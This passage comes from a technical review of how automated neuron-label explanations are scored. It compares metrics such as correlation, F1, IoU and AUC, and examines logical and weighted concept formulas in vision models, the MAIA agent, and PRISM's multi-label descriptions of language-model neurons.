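NeuronEval also compared the metrics on units with a known correct label. It scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label, more than a million pairs in total, and measured how consistently the correct pairs outranked the wrong ones. This measure is itself an AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pair scores above every wrong one and close to 0 for guessing.

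Plain correlation had the highest average score over ten settings, 0.8765, followed by cosine similarity (0.8666), AUPRC (0.8406), and F1 and IoU (0.8140 each). Precision failed the label tests but scored 0.8039 here, almost as high as F1 and IoU, which passed them. Top-and-random correlation averaged 0.6606.

The gap between the two kinds of sampling depends on which wrong answers are among the candidates. With 1,000 ImageNet categories as candidates, correlation scored 0.9998 on the full data and 0.9993 on the top-and-random sample. The researchers then added 400 broader categories and matching units. Correlation fell to 0.94 on the full data and 0.44 on the top-and-random sample, while recall fell from 0.999 to 0.08. A sample dominated by strong examples can separate "dog" from "flamingo" much more easily than "dog" from "animal". Broad labels don't fully explain the gap, though. For GPT-2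 XL's output neurons, where every candidate is a single token, correlation scored 0.9986 on the full data and 0.7695 on the top-and-random sample.

Cosine similarity did well in this comparison, but it is sensitive to constant shifts in activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, the cosine similarity result fell from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation did not change, because it subtracts the average first. The next layer can cancel a constant shift, so the shift has no functional meaning, and the researchers recommend correlation instead.

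### A polysemantic neuron as an OR of concepts

Most of the units in these tests have a single function. Oikarinen and colleagues connect the tests to polysemantic neurons by modeling such a neuron as an OR of its concepts, active whenever at least one of them is present. A label that names only one of the concepts is then too specific, just as "black cat" is too specific for a neuron active on all cats. The Missing Labels Test checks for this error, so precision, inverse AUC and mean activation difference are unreliable for detecting that a label has left out a concept.

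The test removes half of the labels, and a second concept may account for much less than half of a unit's activity. In a follow-up check on one image model, the smallest removal was a quarter. The loss for any share is easy to work out. Suppose a label omits a share m of the inputs on which a unit is active and is otherwise exact. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1 − m, so

F1 = 2(1 − m) / (2 − m)

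For a unit active on a share γ of all inputs, with activity counted as on or off, the correlation is

r = √(1 − m) × √((1 − γ) / (1 − (1 − m)γ))

The second factor is close to 1 when γ is small, so r ≈ √(1 − m). The paper's simulations match this approximation. With half the labels missing and a unit active on one input in a thousand, correlation fell by 0.147 on the rescaled range, which is a drop from 1 to 0.71 on the usual range.

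| Share omitted (m) | IoU | F1 | Correlation, rarely active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the missing share m is small, F1 and correlation both fall by about m/2. Omitting a concept behind 5% of a unit's activity therefore lowers a label's score by about 0.025. That is well above the 0.001 needed to count as a fall, so both metrics detect the omission when every input has a correct label. But a researcher who sees a score of 0.97 cannot tell a missing concept from a few labelling mistakes.

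Choosing between candidate labels by F1 does not help much either. A vaguer label that covers all of the unit's activity with precision p has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is higher than the narrow label's only if p is greater than 1 − m. When m is 0.05, the vague label needs a precision above 95%. The label that omits the smaller concept will therefore usually win, unless the explainer proposes one that joins both concepts with "or".

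The formula for rarely active units also applies when each concept activates the unit at its own constant level, but m is then the omitted share of the squared activation. When recipes activated the neuron less strongly than citations did, they made up 40% of the active passages but only about 10% of the squared activation, so "legal citations" reached a correlation of about 0.95.

### Omissions that are not random

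The researchers describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. One reason for caution about a pass is that the Missing Labels Test removes labels at random, from strong and weak activations alike, while real omissions tend to involve weak activations, which the explainer seldom sees.

This difference matters most for top-and-random sampling. In the simulations, randomly removing half the labels lowered the top-and-random score every time, but an explanation that omits a weaker concept, as with the citations-and-recipes neuron, will usually score no lower. Recall easily passes the Missing Labels Test, but it has the same problem when raters see only the strongest examples.

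Oikarinen and colleagues partly address this objection by replacing the random subsets with real subcategories. For 400 broad-category neurons in an ImageNet classifier, they used the largest subcategory as the incomplete label. Correlation still fell for every neuron, and F1 fell for 92% of them, compared with 97% under random removal. These subcategories are coherent concepts, but they are closely related to one another, unlike court citations and recipes. The check also does not show what happens when one subcategory activates the neuron much less than the others.

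The OR model is a simplification. A real unit may respond to two concepts only when they occur together, or to one of them only in certain contexts. A third concept may lower its activation. A label that correctly lists every concept would still predict such a unit's activations badly, and the low score would not be due to a missing concept.

### The cost of an unbiased sample

Scoring on the full dataset avoids the bias of top-and-random sampling but requires a judgement on every input. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one label for one neuron in an image model would cost about $600, with three paid raters per image. The raters in the study were also wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept is present in 100 of 100,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and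 wrongly mark about 13,000 others.

A small random sample takes less work to score but may contain no tokens that activate the latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a latent active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. The label "Socrates" would then have perfect accuracy because it correctly predicts that the latent is inactive throughout, and so would any other label that fits none of the sampled tokens.

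The crowdsourcing study used importance sampling as a compromise. This method draws inputs more often when their activation is high and an image-text model predicts that the label fits, then weights each input to correct for the uneven sampling. Unlike top-and-random sampling, it keeps the expected score close to the full-data value. It needed about 30 times fewer judgements than uniform sampling for the same accuracy, and a statistical method for combining the raters' answers reduced the number by a further factor of about five.

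With 90 images and two raters per image, the price fell to $0.72 per label, but the expected error in the correlation was still 12% to 16%, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. Under the formula for rarely active units, omitting a concept lowers the correlation by that much only if the concept accounts for 23% to 29% of the unit's activity. Researchers can use such samples to compare labelling methods across hundreds of neurons, because many of the errors average out, but the samples are too noisy to show that one neuron's label lacks a small concept.

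### Tests on generated inputs

Some evaluations generate rare examples instead of searching for them. A language model writes texts that fit the label, or an image model draws pictures that do, and the researcher checks whether the unit is more active on these than on ordinary data. This works well for detecting labels that are too broad. If a neuron is active only on dogs, it will be inactive on many of the pictures generated for "animal".

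An omitted concept is much harder to find this way, because the generator writes from the label. Given the label "Socrates", it is unlikely to write about Los Angeles. The omitted concept can then appear only in the ordinary data used for comparison, where it is rare.

The choice of metric adds to the problem. These evaluations set c to 1 for generated inputs and 0 for everything else, but some of the ordinary inputs also fit the label, so c has missing labels from the start, much like the lists in the Missing Labels Test. Researchers sensibly choose metrics that tolerate missing labels, mostly inverse AUC and mean activation difference. But a metric that ignores active inputs with a missing label also ignores active inputs that belong to a second concept. If the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles responds equally to both and they are equally common, "Socrates" gets an inverse AUC above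 0.9999.

Such tests are still in use. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) scores image-neuron labels by mean activation and AUC on generated pictures, though it also reports a simulation correlation. PRISM, which gives one neuron several descriptions, relies on the affected metrics too.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated inputs only for precision and measuring recall on natural data, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division. Its "clarity" score compares a unit's activations on generated and natural texts. Its "purity" score uses only natural texts, which a language model has rated for whether they fit the label, and it falls when texts that do not fit also activate the unit strongly. In one example, the label captures a unit's main concept, and low purity shows that the unit also responds to others. *FADE*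 also reports low purity for many neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose labels had high simulation scores. Purity was worse among the 10% with the highest simulation scores than in the whole sample.

However, purity depends on the order of the activations, not their size. If every text that fits the label activates the unit more than every text that does not, purity is a perfect 1, even when a weaker second concept accounts for half of the active texts.

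## Concepts combined by logic or by weights in vision models

In image models, researchers can search for labels that combine several concepts, without relying on an explainer to propose them. People have annotated the concepts in some image collections pixel by pixel, so a program can try thousands of combinations and score each one against a neuron's activations.

### Searching for a logical formula

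Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, apply this idea to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small, old image classifier, in a version that recognises types of place. Each of the layer's 512 units produces a grid of activations, one for each region of an image. They stretch this grid to the size of the image so that every pixel has an activation, and count a pixel as active if its activation is among the unit's highest 0.5% over all images. They then compare the resulting yes-or-no mask with the annotated masks of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours.

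Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks the single concept whose mask has the highest IoU with the unit's mask. Mu and Andreas extend it to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they use beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Attach each further concept to each of the ten, using each operator, and score the results.
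3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat up to the maximum length.

For unit 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best ten-concept formula reached 0.17. It included pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, badminton and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields. The unit responds to sports fields in general, which is hard to guess from "bullring" alone.

The mean IoU across all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. An IoU of 0.099 is still low, equivalent to an F1 of 0.18. Mu and Andreas suggest noisy activations and concepts missing from the annotations as possible reasons.

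They also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% joined some unrelated concepts. The other 88 units had a coherent meaning, but for 28 of them the formula looked like a list of unrelated things. One such formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which describes vertical rails, a concept without an annotation of its own. A strange list is therefore weak evidence of polysemanticity, and the 31% figure depends on how well the inspectors could spot a common pattern.

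### Why longer formulas fit better

A search that allows ten concepts also considers shorter formulas, so raising the limit can only raise the best IoU on the same images. Some increase from 0.059 was therefore guaranteed.

The bar for adding a concept is also low. Write the current IoU as I/U, with both parts counted in pixels. Attaching "OR c" brings in i active pixels and e inactive ones:

new IoU = (I + i) / (U + e)

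This is an improvement whenever i/e is greater than the old IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, a concept helps if more than 5.6% of the pixels it adds are active. This threshold is well above the average rate of 0.5%, but a concept that appears in only one or two images can reach it by luck. Each step has about 33,000 candidates, because ten formulas can each be joined with 1,105 concepts in three ways.

By the same rule, adding "AND NOT c" raises the IoU whenever fewer than 5.6% of the pixels it removes are active. The unit only has to be less active on c than on the rest of the formula, so a NOT term does not show that c suppresses the unit.

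In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) note that their upper limit on the reachable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be any length. They therefore limit formulas to three concepts, and their algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula of that size under the usual restrictions on its structure. It chose a different formula from beam search for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, all older classifiers. On the ResNet units where the two methods disagreed, the fit improved only slightly, from a mean IoU of 0.073 to 0.077.

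Beam search could return a formula that scored close to the best one but had a different meaning. For one unit, it returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. Only the best formula includes dark sinks. Another beam-search result was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data cannot test whether the exclusion should apply to ball pits. The optimal algorithm applied it only to "flower" and got the same IoU.

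### Below the strongest activations

All these formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from that range. They set the neurons of ResNet-50, another older classifier, to zero one at a time and recorded how much each change affected the model's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

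| Images included, strongest activations first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the 100 strongest images matters about eight times as much as an average image, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. However, setting a neuron to zero also removes its usual background level, which the later layers may rely on for every image, so some of the effect on weakly activating images may come from that loss and not from any concept in them.

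*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) covers the lower activations by giving each unit several formulas. The method groups activation values, whereas PRISM and NeuronScope group the texts that activate a neuron. A clustering algorithm divides a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, and a beam search finds a three-concept formula for each range. In one unit of ResNet-18, all the formulas describe streets, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. In another, different ranges correspond to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

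The mean IoU was 0.15 over the five ranges, compared with 0.08 for the method of Mu and Andreas at the same length. Most of that advantage comes from the weakest activations, with a mean of 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. Formulas for the lowest range were often lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the researchers got the same kind from untrained networks. They classed 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second lowest as unspecialised.

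Large masks overlap even when they are unrelated. The expected IoU of two independent masks is about 0.33 if each covers half of all pixels, and about 0.0025 if each covers 0.5%. An IoU of 0.27 for weak activations can therefore be worse evidence than an IoU of 0.09 for strong ones.

La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the top. Much of the difference may come from the stricter test, since all five formulas now have to be related. If each range had an independent 31% chance of bringing in something unrelated, the share would be

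1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

They warn that these judgements are subjective and only indicative.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reduces the dependence on human annotations by letting the user list any concepts and having a segmentation model mark them in the images. With these masks, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for human annotations. The user can add a missing concept such as vertical rails, but the segmentation model's mistakes affect the score.

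### Giving each concept a weight

Oikarinen and Weng replace the logical formula with a weighted sum. The predicted activation on an image x is

s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image. These probabilities come either from dataset labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

The researchers first fit a regression that predicts the neuron's activations from all the candidate concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A greedy search then builds a short explanation. At each step, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no concept raises the correlation by more than 0.02. Finally, the researchers refit the weights of the chosen concepts with a regression that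 has no penalty.

Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 is most active on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less active on dogs. Older methods that use only the most strongly activating images gave explanations that covered snow but not dogs, while the weighted sum included both.

A simplified version of this neuron shows how weights differ from logic. Out of 1,000 images, 20 show snow and produce an activation of 10, 100 show dogs and produce an activation of 4, and the rest produce 0. No image shows both snow and dogs.

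| Explanation | IoU, top 2% counted as active | IoU, all activations above 0 counted as active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Dog | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Snow OR dog | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 × snow + 4 × dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the last row, IoU is calculated by applying the same threshold to the predicted and real activations. OR treats a dog and a snowfield as equal, so the best logical formula depends entirely on the threshold. At the top 2%, adding "dog" lowers a perfect score. The weights show that snow matters more, and fitting them requires no threshold.

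Weights are also limited, because they assume that effects add up. For a picture of dogs in snow, the sum predicts 14. A logical formula can describe a neuron that instead stays at 10, or one that responds to dogs only when there is no snow, but a sum of separate concepts cannot.

### Simulation on images

To score an explanation, a second, larger SigLIP model estimates the probability of each concept in images not used in the fitting. The simulated activation is the weighted sum of these probabilities. Scoring then works as in OpenAI's test for GPT-2 XL, but it takes little enough compute to run on 10,000 randomly chosen images, so top-and-random sampling is unnecessary.

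On ResNet-50, the mean correlation was 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, another method that gives one concept per neuron. Weighted sums reached 0.29 with dataset labels and 0.38 with SigLIP, but they used between four and five concepts on average, so some improvement is expected. Length doesn't explain all of the gain, because on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the SigLIP version scored 0.35 with an average of only 1.8 concepts, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect.

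Two related SigLIP models may also make the same errors. With a simulator from a different model family, the score of the SigLIP explanations on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30 but was still the highest.

A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations, and the mean ablation score was 0.07 out of 1. Oikarinen and Weng think these scores are low mainly because many neurons have no simple explanation.

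### Held-out data and a price for length

Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70% of the images, choose the number of concepts on another 10%, and report scores on the remaining 20%. A concept that matched a few training images by luck usually does not match new ones, so it does not raise the score. Mu and Andreas search and score on the same images, so their increase from 0.059 to 0.099 reflects both real structure and lucky matches, and the published averages do not show how much comes from each.

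More candidates do not always help on new images either. The SigLIP explanations for ResNet-50 scored 0.34 when chosen from 1,000 ImageNet class names. A mixed list of 8,438 concepts raised this to 0.38, but a list of the 20,000 most common English words gave 0.36, perhaps because the word list is noisier and lacks some precise class names.

Held-out data does not stop an explanation from growing. If a neuron really does respond slightly to a hundred things, each will improve the prediction on new images too, and the reader ends up with a list of a hundred items. The required gain of 0.02 acts as a price per concept. At a correlation of 0.36, a new concept has to account for about 1.5% more of the variance:

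0.38² − 0.36² ≈ 0.015

When the fit is nearly perfect, the same rule requires about 4%, so it drops small concepts even when they are real. Without the stopping rule, explanations with five concepts per neuron scored 0.377 and those with four scored 0.355. With the rule, explanations averaged 4.7 concepts and also scored 0.377, and only the neurons that needed long explanations got them.

A fair comparison between explanations of different lengths should give both the held-out score and the number of concepts. Clustered explanations can contain 15 concepts per neuron, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too many for a reader to take in.

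### Neurons built to respond to A or B

Nobody knows how many concepts a correct explanation of a real neuron should contain. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces 85 artificial neurons for which the number is known. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and a third group responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. An object detector finds the concepts in each image, and its confidence serves as the neuron's activation.

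The researchers used these neurons to test MAIA, an agent based on GPT-4V, a vision-language model now several generations old. MAIA starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, forms a hypothesis, and writes small programs to test it on images that it generates or edits. The researchers compared its labels with those of MILAN, a model that captions the top images in a single pass, and those of human experts, who labelled a quarter of the neurons with the same tools as MAIA. Human judges saw the true description of each artificial neuron next to two proposed labels and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' label to MILAN's in 83%.

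These percentages only compare labels with each other. "Trains" would score better than "round objects" for the trains-or-instruments neuron, even though it leaves out one of the two concepts. The percentages also combine results for all three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found both concepts. The artificial neurons may be easier to label than real ones. If both concepts are equally common and activate a neuron equally, the 15 images that activate it most will almost certainly include both, which was not the case for snow and dogs in neuron 136.

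A second test can reveal a concept that a label omits. GPT-4 writes a shared pool of image descriptions from the labels given by MAIA, MILAN and the experts. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven descriptions that fit best and the seven that fit worst, and an image generator draws them. If a neuron responds to trains or dogs but one label is just "trains", a picture of a dog may be among the seven worst fits and still activate the neuron strongly. This avoids a weakness of tests that generate images from one label alone, but as Shaham and colleagues acknowledge, it reveals the omission only if another label leads to a picture of a dog.

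*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that running the MAIA agent with the newer GPT-4o cost about $65 for 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 vision transformer neurons, including repeats for neurons that got no description the first time. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), MAIA is impractical for a dictionary of thousands of latents but affordable for a handful of selected concepts. Later systems, such as OpenMAIA (described in *LINE*, 2026), also let a model choose its own experiments.

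### Neurons that respond to an absence

NOT in a logical formula suggests that a concept turns the neuron off. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, tested this directly. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with one positive and one negative connection:

a = ReLU(collie − leonberger)

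This neuron is active when the network detects a Border Collie and no features of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. The second condition is hard to notice in ordinary photographs because few collie pictures also contain Leonberger features. If 1% of them do, the label "Border Collie" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.99, so leaving out the second condition barely lowers its score.

To find such effects, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activate each neuron in the last layer of several ImageNet models and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. The table gives mean activations for two of the models.

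| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From the images that activate the neuron least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Patches from the least activating images suppressed the neurons far more than random patches did, so the absence of a feature does affect these models. In examples from ResNet-50, neurons that supported one class were often suppressed by features of similar classes.

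The NOT concepts in Mu and Andreas's formulas had no such effect. For the VGG19 neurons with a NOT in their formula, mean activation was 2.53 on random patches and 2.51 on patches showing the excluded concept. On ResNet-50, it was 0.15 for both. The formula "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" may correctly describe where a unit is active, but it is not evidence that blue suppresses the unit.

Weighted sums can miss suppression for a different reason. After the ReLU, an image that strongly suppresses a neuron gives zero, just as an irrelevant image does. Fitting the weights to the values before the ReLU would preserve the difference, but the greedy search, which currently tries the highest weights first, would also have to try large negative ones.

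## PRISM and NeuronScope, which give one neuron several descriptions

The searches for logical and weighted formulas need a list of concepts and a way to find them in every image. No annotated collection covers everything a neuron in a language model might respond to. PRISM and NeuronScope therefore ask a language model to write several separate labels for each neuron. PRISM groups the texts that activate a neuron and labels each group, while NeuronScope writes explanations first and then groups them.

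### How PRISM produces five labels

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, start from a large collection of web text, which they cut into excerpts of 512 tokens. They average the neuron's activation over each excerpt and then follow three steps:

1. They take 1,000 excerpts, evenly spaced by rank across the top 1% of these averages.
2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the vectors into five clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
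3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, reads the 20 excerpts with the highest averages in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes one phrase describing what they share.

The even spacing is better than looking at a handful of top examples. The invented neuron for citations and recipes is active on exactly 1% of passages, and 40% of those are recipes. PRISM's sample would contain about 600 citations and 400 recipes, even if recipes activate the neuron much less than citations do. The two kinds of text are so different that k-means should separate them, and the explainer would then receive examples of both.

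However, the clusters reflect the topics of the excerpts, which may have little to do with what activates the unit. PRISM gave one dictionary latent in GPT-2 Small the labels "A person's name containing 'ib'" and "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis". "IBM" and "fibrosis" also contain the letters "ib", so the latent may respond to a single spelling pattern even though the labels sound unrelated.

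### Measuring how different the labels are

PRISM's polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a unit's labels. With five labels, this is an average over ten pairs. Despite the name, a low score means the unit is polysemantic, because its labels have little in common.

To check the score against human judgement, Kopf and colleagues paid seven students from outside the project to label the clusters for eight units and rate how similar their own labels were. The ratings were generally higher when PRISM's scores were higher. The human rating was 0.40 for a GPT-2 Small latent with a PRISM score of 0.30, and 0.90 and 0.80 for two latents with high PRISM scores. The study supports the labelling and the similarity measure, but the sample is small, and because the students worked from PRISM's clusters, it cannot show whether the clusters include everything the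 unit responds to.

The score depends on how k-means happens to divide the texts. Suppose two labels for the same concept have a similarity of 0.8 and two labels for different concepts have 0.3. If the citations-and-recipes neuron gets three citation clusters and two recipe clusters, four of the ten pairs of labels share a concept, and the score is 0.50. With four citation clusters and one recipe cluster, six pairs share a concept, and the score is 0.60. A neuron with five loosely related labels, each pair at 0.5, would also score 0.50, so the score does not give the number of concepts.

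The similarity can also be low because the labels are bad. When Kopf and colleagues gave units random labels from other units, the similarity was usually well below that of the real labels. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the two were often close. These neurons may be very polysemantic, or the explainer may have failed to find what their texts had in common.

### Testing each label on generated text

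PRISM's second measure, the description score, is one of the tests on generated inputs. It adapts a method for image models from *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024). *CoSy* checked the method on the output neurons of a ResNet-18 classifier, where the correct label is the class name. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98, and random labels 0.47. *LINE* still used the CoSy method in 2026.

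For PRISM, Gemini writes ten texts per label, and 1,000 random texts from another collection serve as the control. The description score consists of two numbers:

- AUC is the chance that a random generated text activates the unit more than a random control text does. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Mean activation difference is the gap between the average activations on the two sets of texts, divided here by the standard deviation on the control texts.

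The table gives average AUC over 60 units per model (59 for GPT-2 Small). Kopf and colleagues compare PRISM with published labels from OpenAI, Neuronpedia and the research lab Transluce. Transluce writes several candidate labels per neuron and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. A simpler baseline uses one label based on the five strongest examples. "Output-centric" labels also draw on a unit's effect on the model's output.

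| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma 2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Transluce | – | 0.59 | – | – |
| Neuronpedia | – | – | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Output-centric | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Five strongest examples | – | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| PRISM, mean of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

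The published table also gives 0.53 for the five-examples baseline on GPT-2 XL. That entry is identical to the GPT-2 Small entry, including the 11.86% of units with a positive mean difference. That percentage is 7 out of 59, which is impossible with 60 neurons, so the entry is probably a copying error.

### The advantage of five attempts

On GPT-2 XL, PRISM's average label scored practically the same as OpenAI's label, 0.65 compared with 0.64. PRISM's best label scored 0.85, but PRISM had five attempts per neuron and OpenAI had only one.

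A control experiment shows how much taking the best of five labels raises the score. Kopf and colleagues replaced each neuron's labels with labels written for other neurons in the same model. The mean AUC fell to 0.52, close to guessing, but the best of five was still 0.65. The best of five labels for the wrong neurons therefore did as well as OpenAI's single label for the right one. In a second control, Gemini labelled clusters of random sentences, and the best of five reached 0.68 with a mean of 0.54. Only the means are near random, although the paper describes both controls that way.

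Some of this advantage is noise from the small number of test texts. Even if a label has nothing to do with a neuron, its AUC will vary around 0.5 by chance. With 10 generated texts and 1,000 control texts, the standard deviation is

√((10 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.09

The highest of five independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, so the best of five irrelevant labels would have an AUC of about 0.61. The shuffled labels did a little better, perhaps because some of them happened to fit their new neuron, or because ten texts written from one label are more alike than ten independent texts.

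PRISM's labels do carry information. Compared with shuffled labels, the mean is higher by 0.13 and the best by 0.20. To compare them with OpenAI's labels, though, both methods need the same number of attempts. Kopf and colleagues varied the number of clusters on GPT-2 XL, including a version with only one:

| Clusters (k) | Best label | Mean of all labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
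| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

With a single label, PRISM scores 0.75 and OpenAI 0.64, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap. About half of the improvement from 0.64 to 0.85 therefore appears before PRISM divides the texts. That half may come from the newer explainer, or from choosing excerpts by average activation, which the test also measures.

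The rest of the increase looks much like the effect of more attempts. For 3, 5 and 10 normally distributed values, the highest is on average 0.85, 1.16 and 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing the differences in the table by these numbers gives 0.15, 0.17 and 0.18, so the spread between labels hardly changes with k. Some of that spread reflects real differences in quality, and the experiment cannot separate those differences from luck. One remedy would be to choose the best label with ten texts and score it on ten new ones.

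The result also depends on which model writes the test texts. With Qwen3 32B in place of Gemini, the score of the best of PRISM's five labels fell from 0.85 to 0.58, their mean from 0.65 to 0.53, and the score of OpenAI's label from 0.64 to 0.54. PRISM's best label still scored higher than OpenAI's with all three alternative models, but its mean fell slightly below OpenAI's each time. Changing the model that writes the labels mattered less, and the best score stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

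Neither the best score nor the mean score shows how much of a neuron's activity the labels cover. Suppose the invented neuron's activation is 10 on citations and 4 on recipes, and the control texts contain 0.6% citations and 0.4% recipes. The label "legal citations" has an AUC of 0.997. Adding the correct label "recipes", with an AUC of 0.992, leaves the best score unchanged and slightly lowers the mean. Five copies of "legal citations" would score 0.997 on both. NeuronEval's tests also showed that this type of AUC hardly responds to omitted concepts.

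### How many clusters does a neuron need?

Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters cannot guarantee that the labels capture all the important concepts. PRISM gives each neuron five labels, so if a neuron has twelve concepts, some labels have to combine unrelated texts. One latent's label was "Home improvements, dental procedures, taxes, and savings accounts". When a neuron has only one concept, that concept's best examples are spread over several clusters.

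*DUNE* (2026) splits neurons much more finely, dividing three neurons in a small Gemma 3 model into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. A method can divide one concept into several subunits, so these numbers are not counts of concepts. But compared with the original neurons, the subunits examined had more specific patterns, such as sports scores, music releases and cell biology. One of the neurons had an automated interpretability score of 0.93 before the split, even though it responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

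The scores also depend on the range of excerpts. PRISM uses the top 1%, and extending this to the top 25% gave almost the same AUC on GPT-2 XL. With excerpts from the three lower quarters, the best score was between 0.69 and 0.74 and the mean between 0.53 and 0.56, only slightly above the random controls. PRISM's labels therefore describe little of what a neuron does at low activations. This may be a limit of the method or of what short labels can describe.

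### Labels for what a unit promotes

The benchmark's output-centric labels come from Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They argue that a description should cover both what activates a unit and what the unit does to the model's output. In one example, a unit is active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A unit can therefore need two descriptions even if it is not polysemantic.

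Two methods find which tokens a unit promotes or suppresses. VocabProj, which takes less compute, multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each possible next token. The unit most promotes the tokens with the highest results and most suppresses those with the lowest. TokenChange sets the unit to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then writes a label from the list of tokens.

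These labels also need to be tested against the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the unit while the model writes text, do the same with two random units, and ask a language model which of the three sets of text matches the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For latents in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on the strongest examples passed 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. On tests of what activates a unit, labels based on the strongest examples usually did better than the other two. Combining the data from all the methods gave the best results overall.

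PRISM's description score tests only what activates a unit, so output-centric labels get no credit for describing the output correctly. The benchmark uses the combined version of these labels, which includes activating examples, so the comparison is at least partly fair.

### Averages over long texts and rarely active latents

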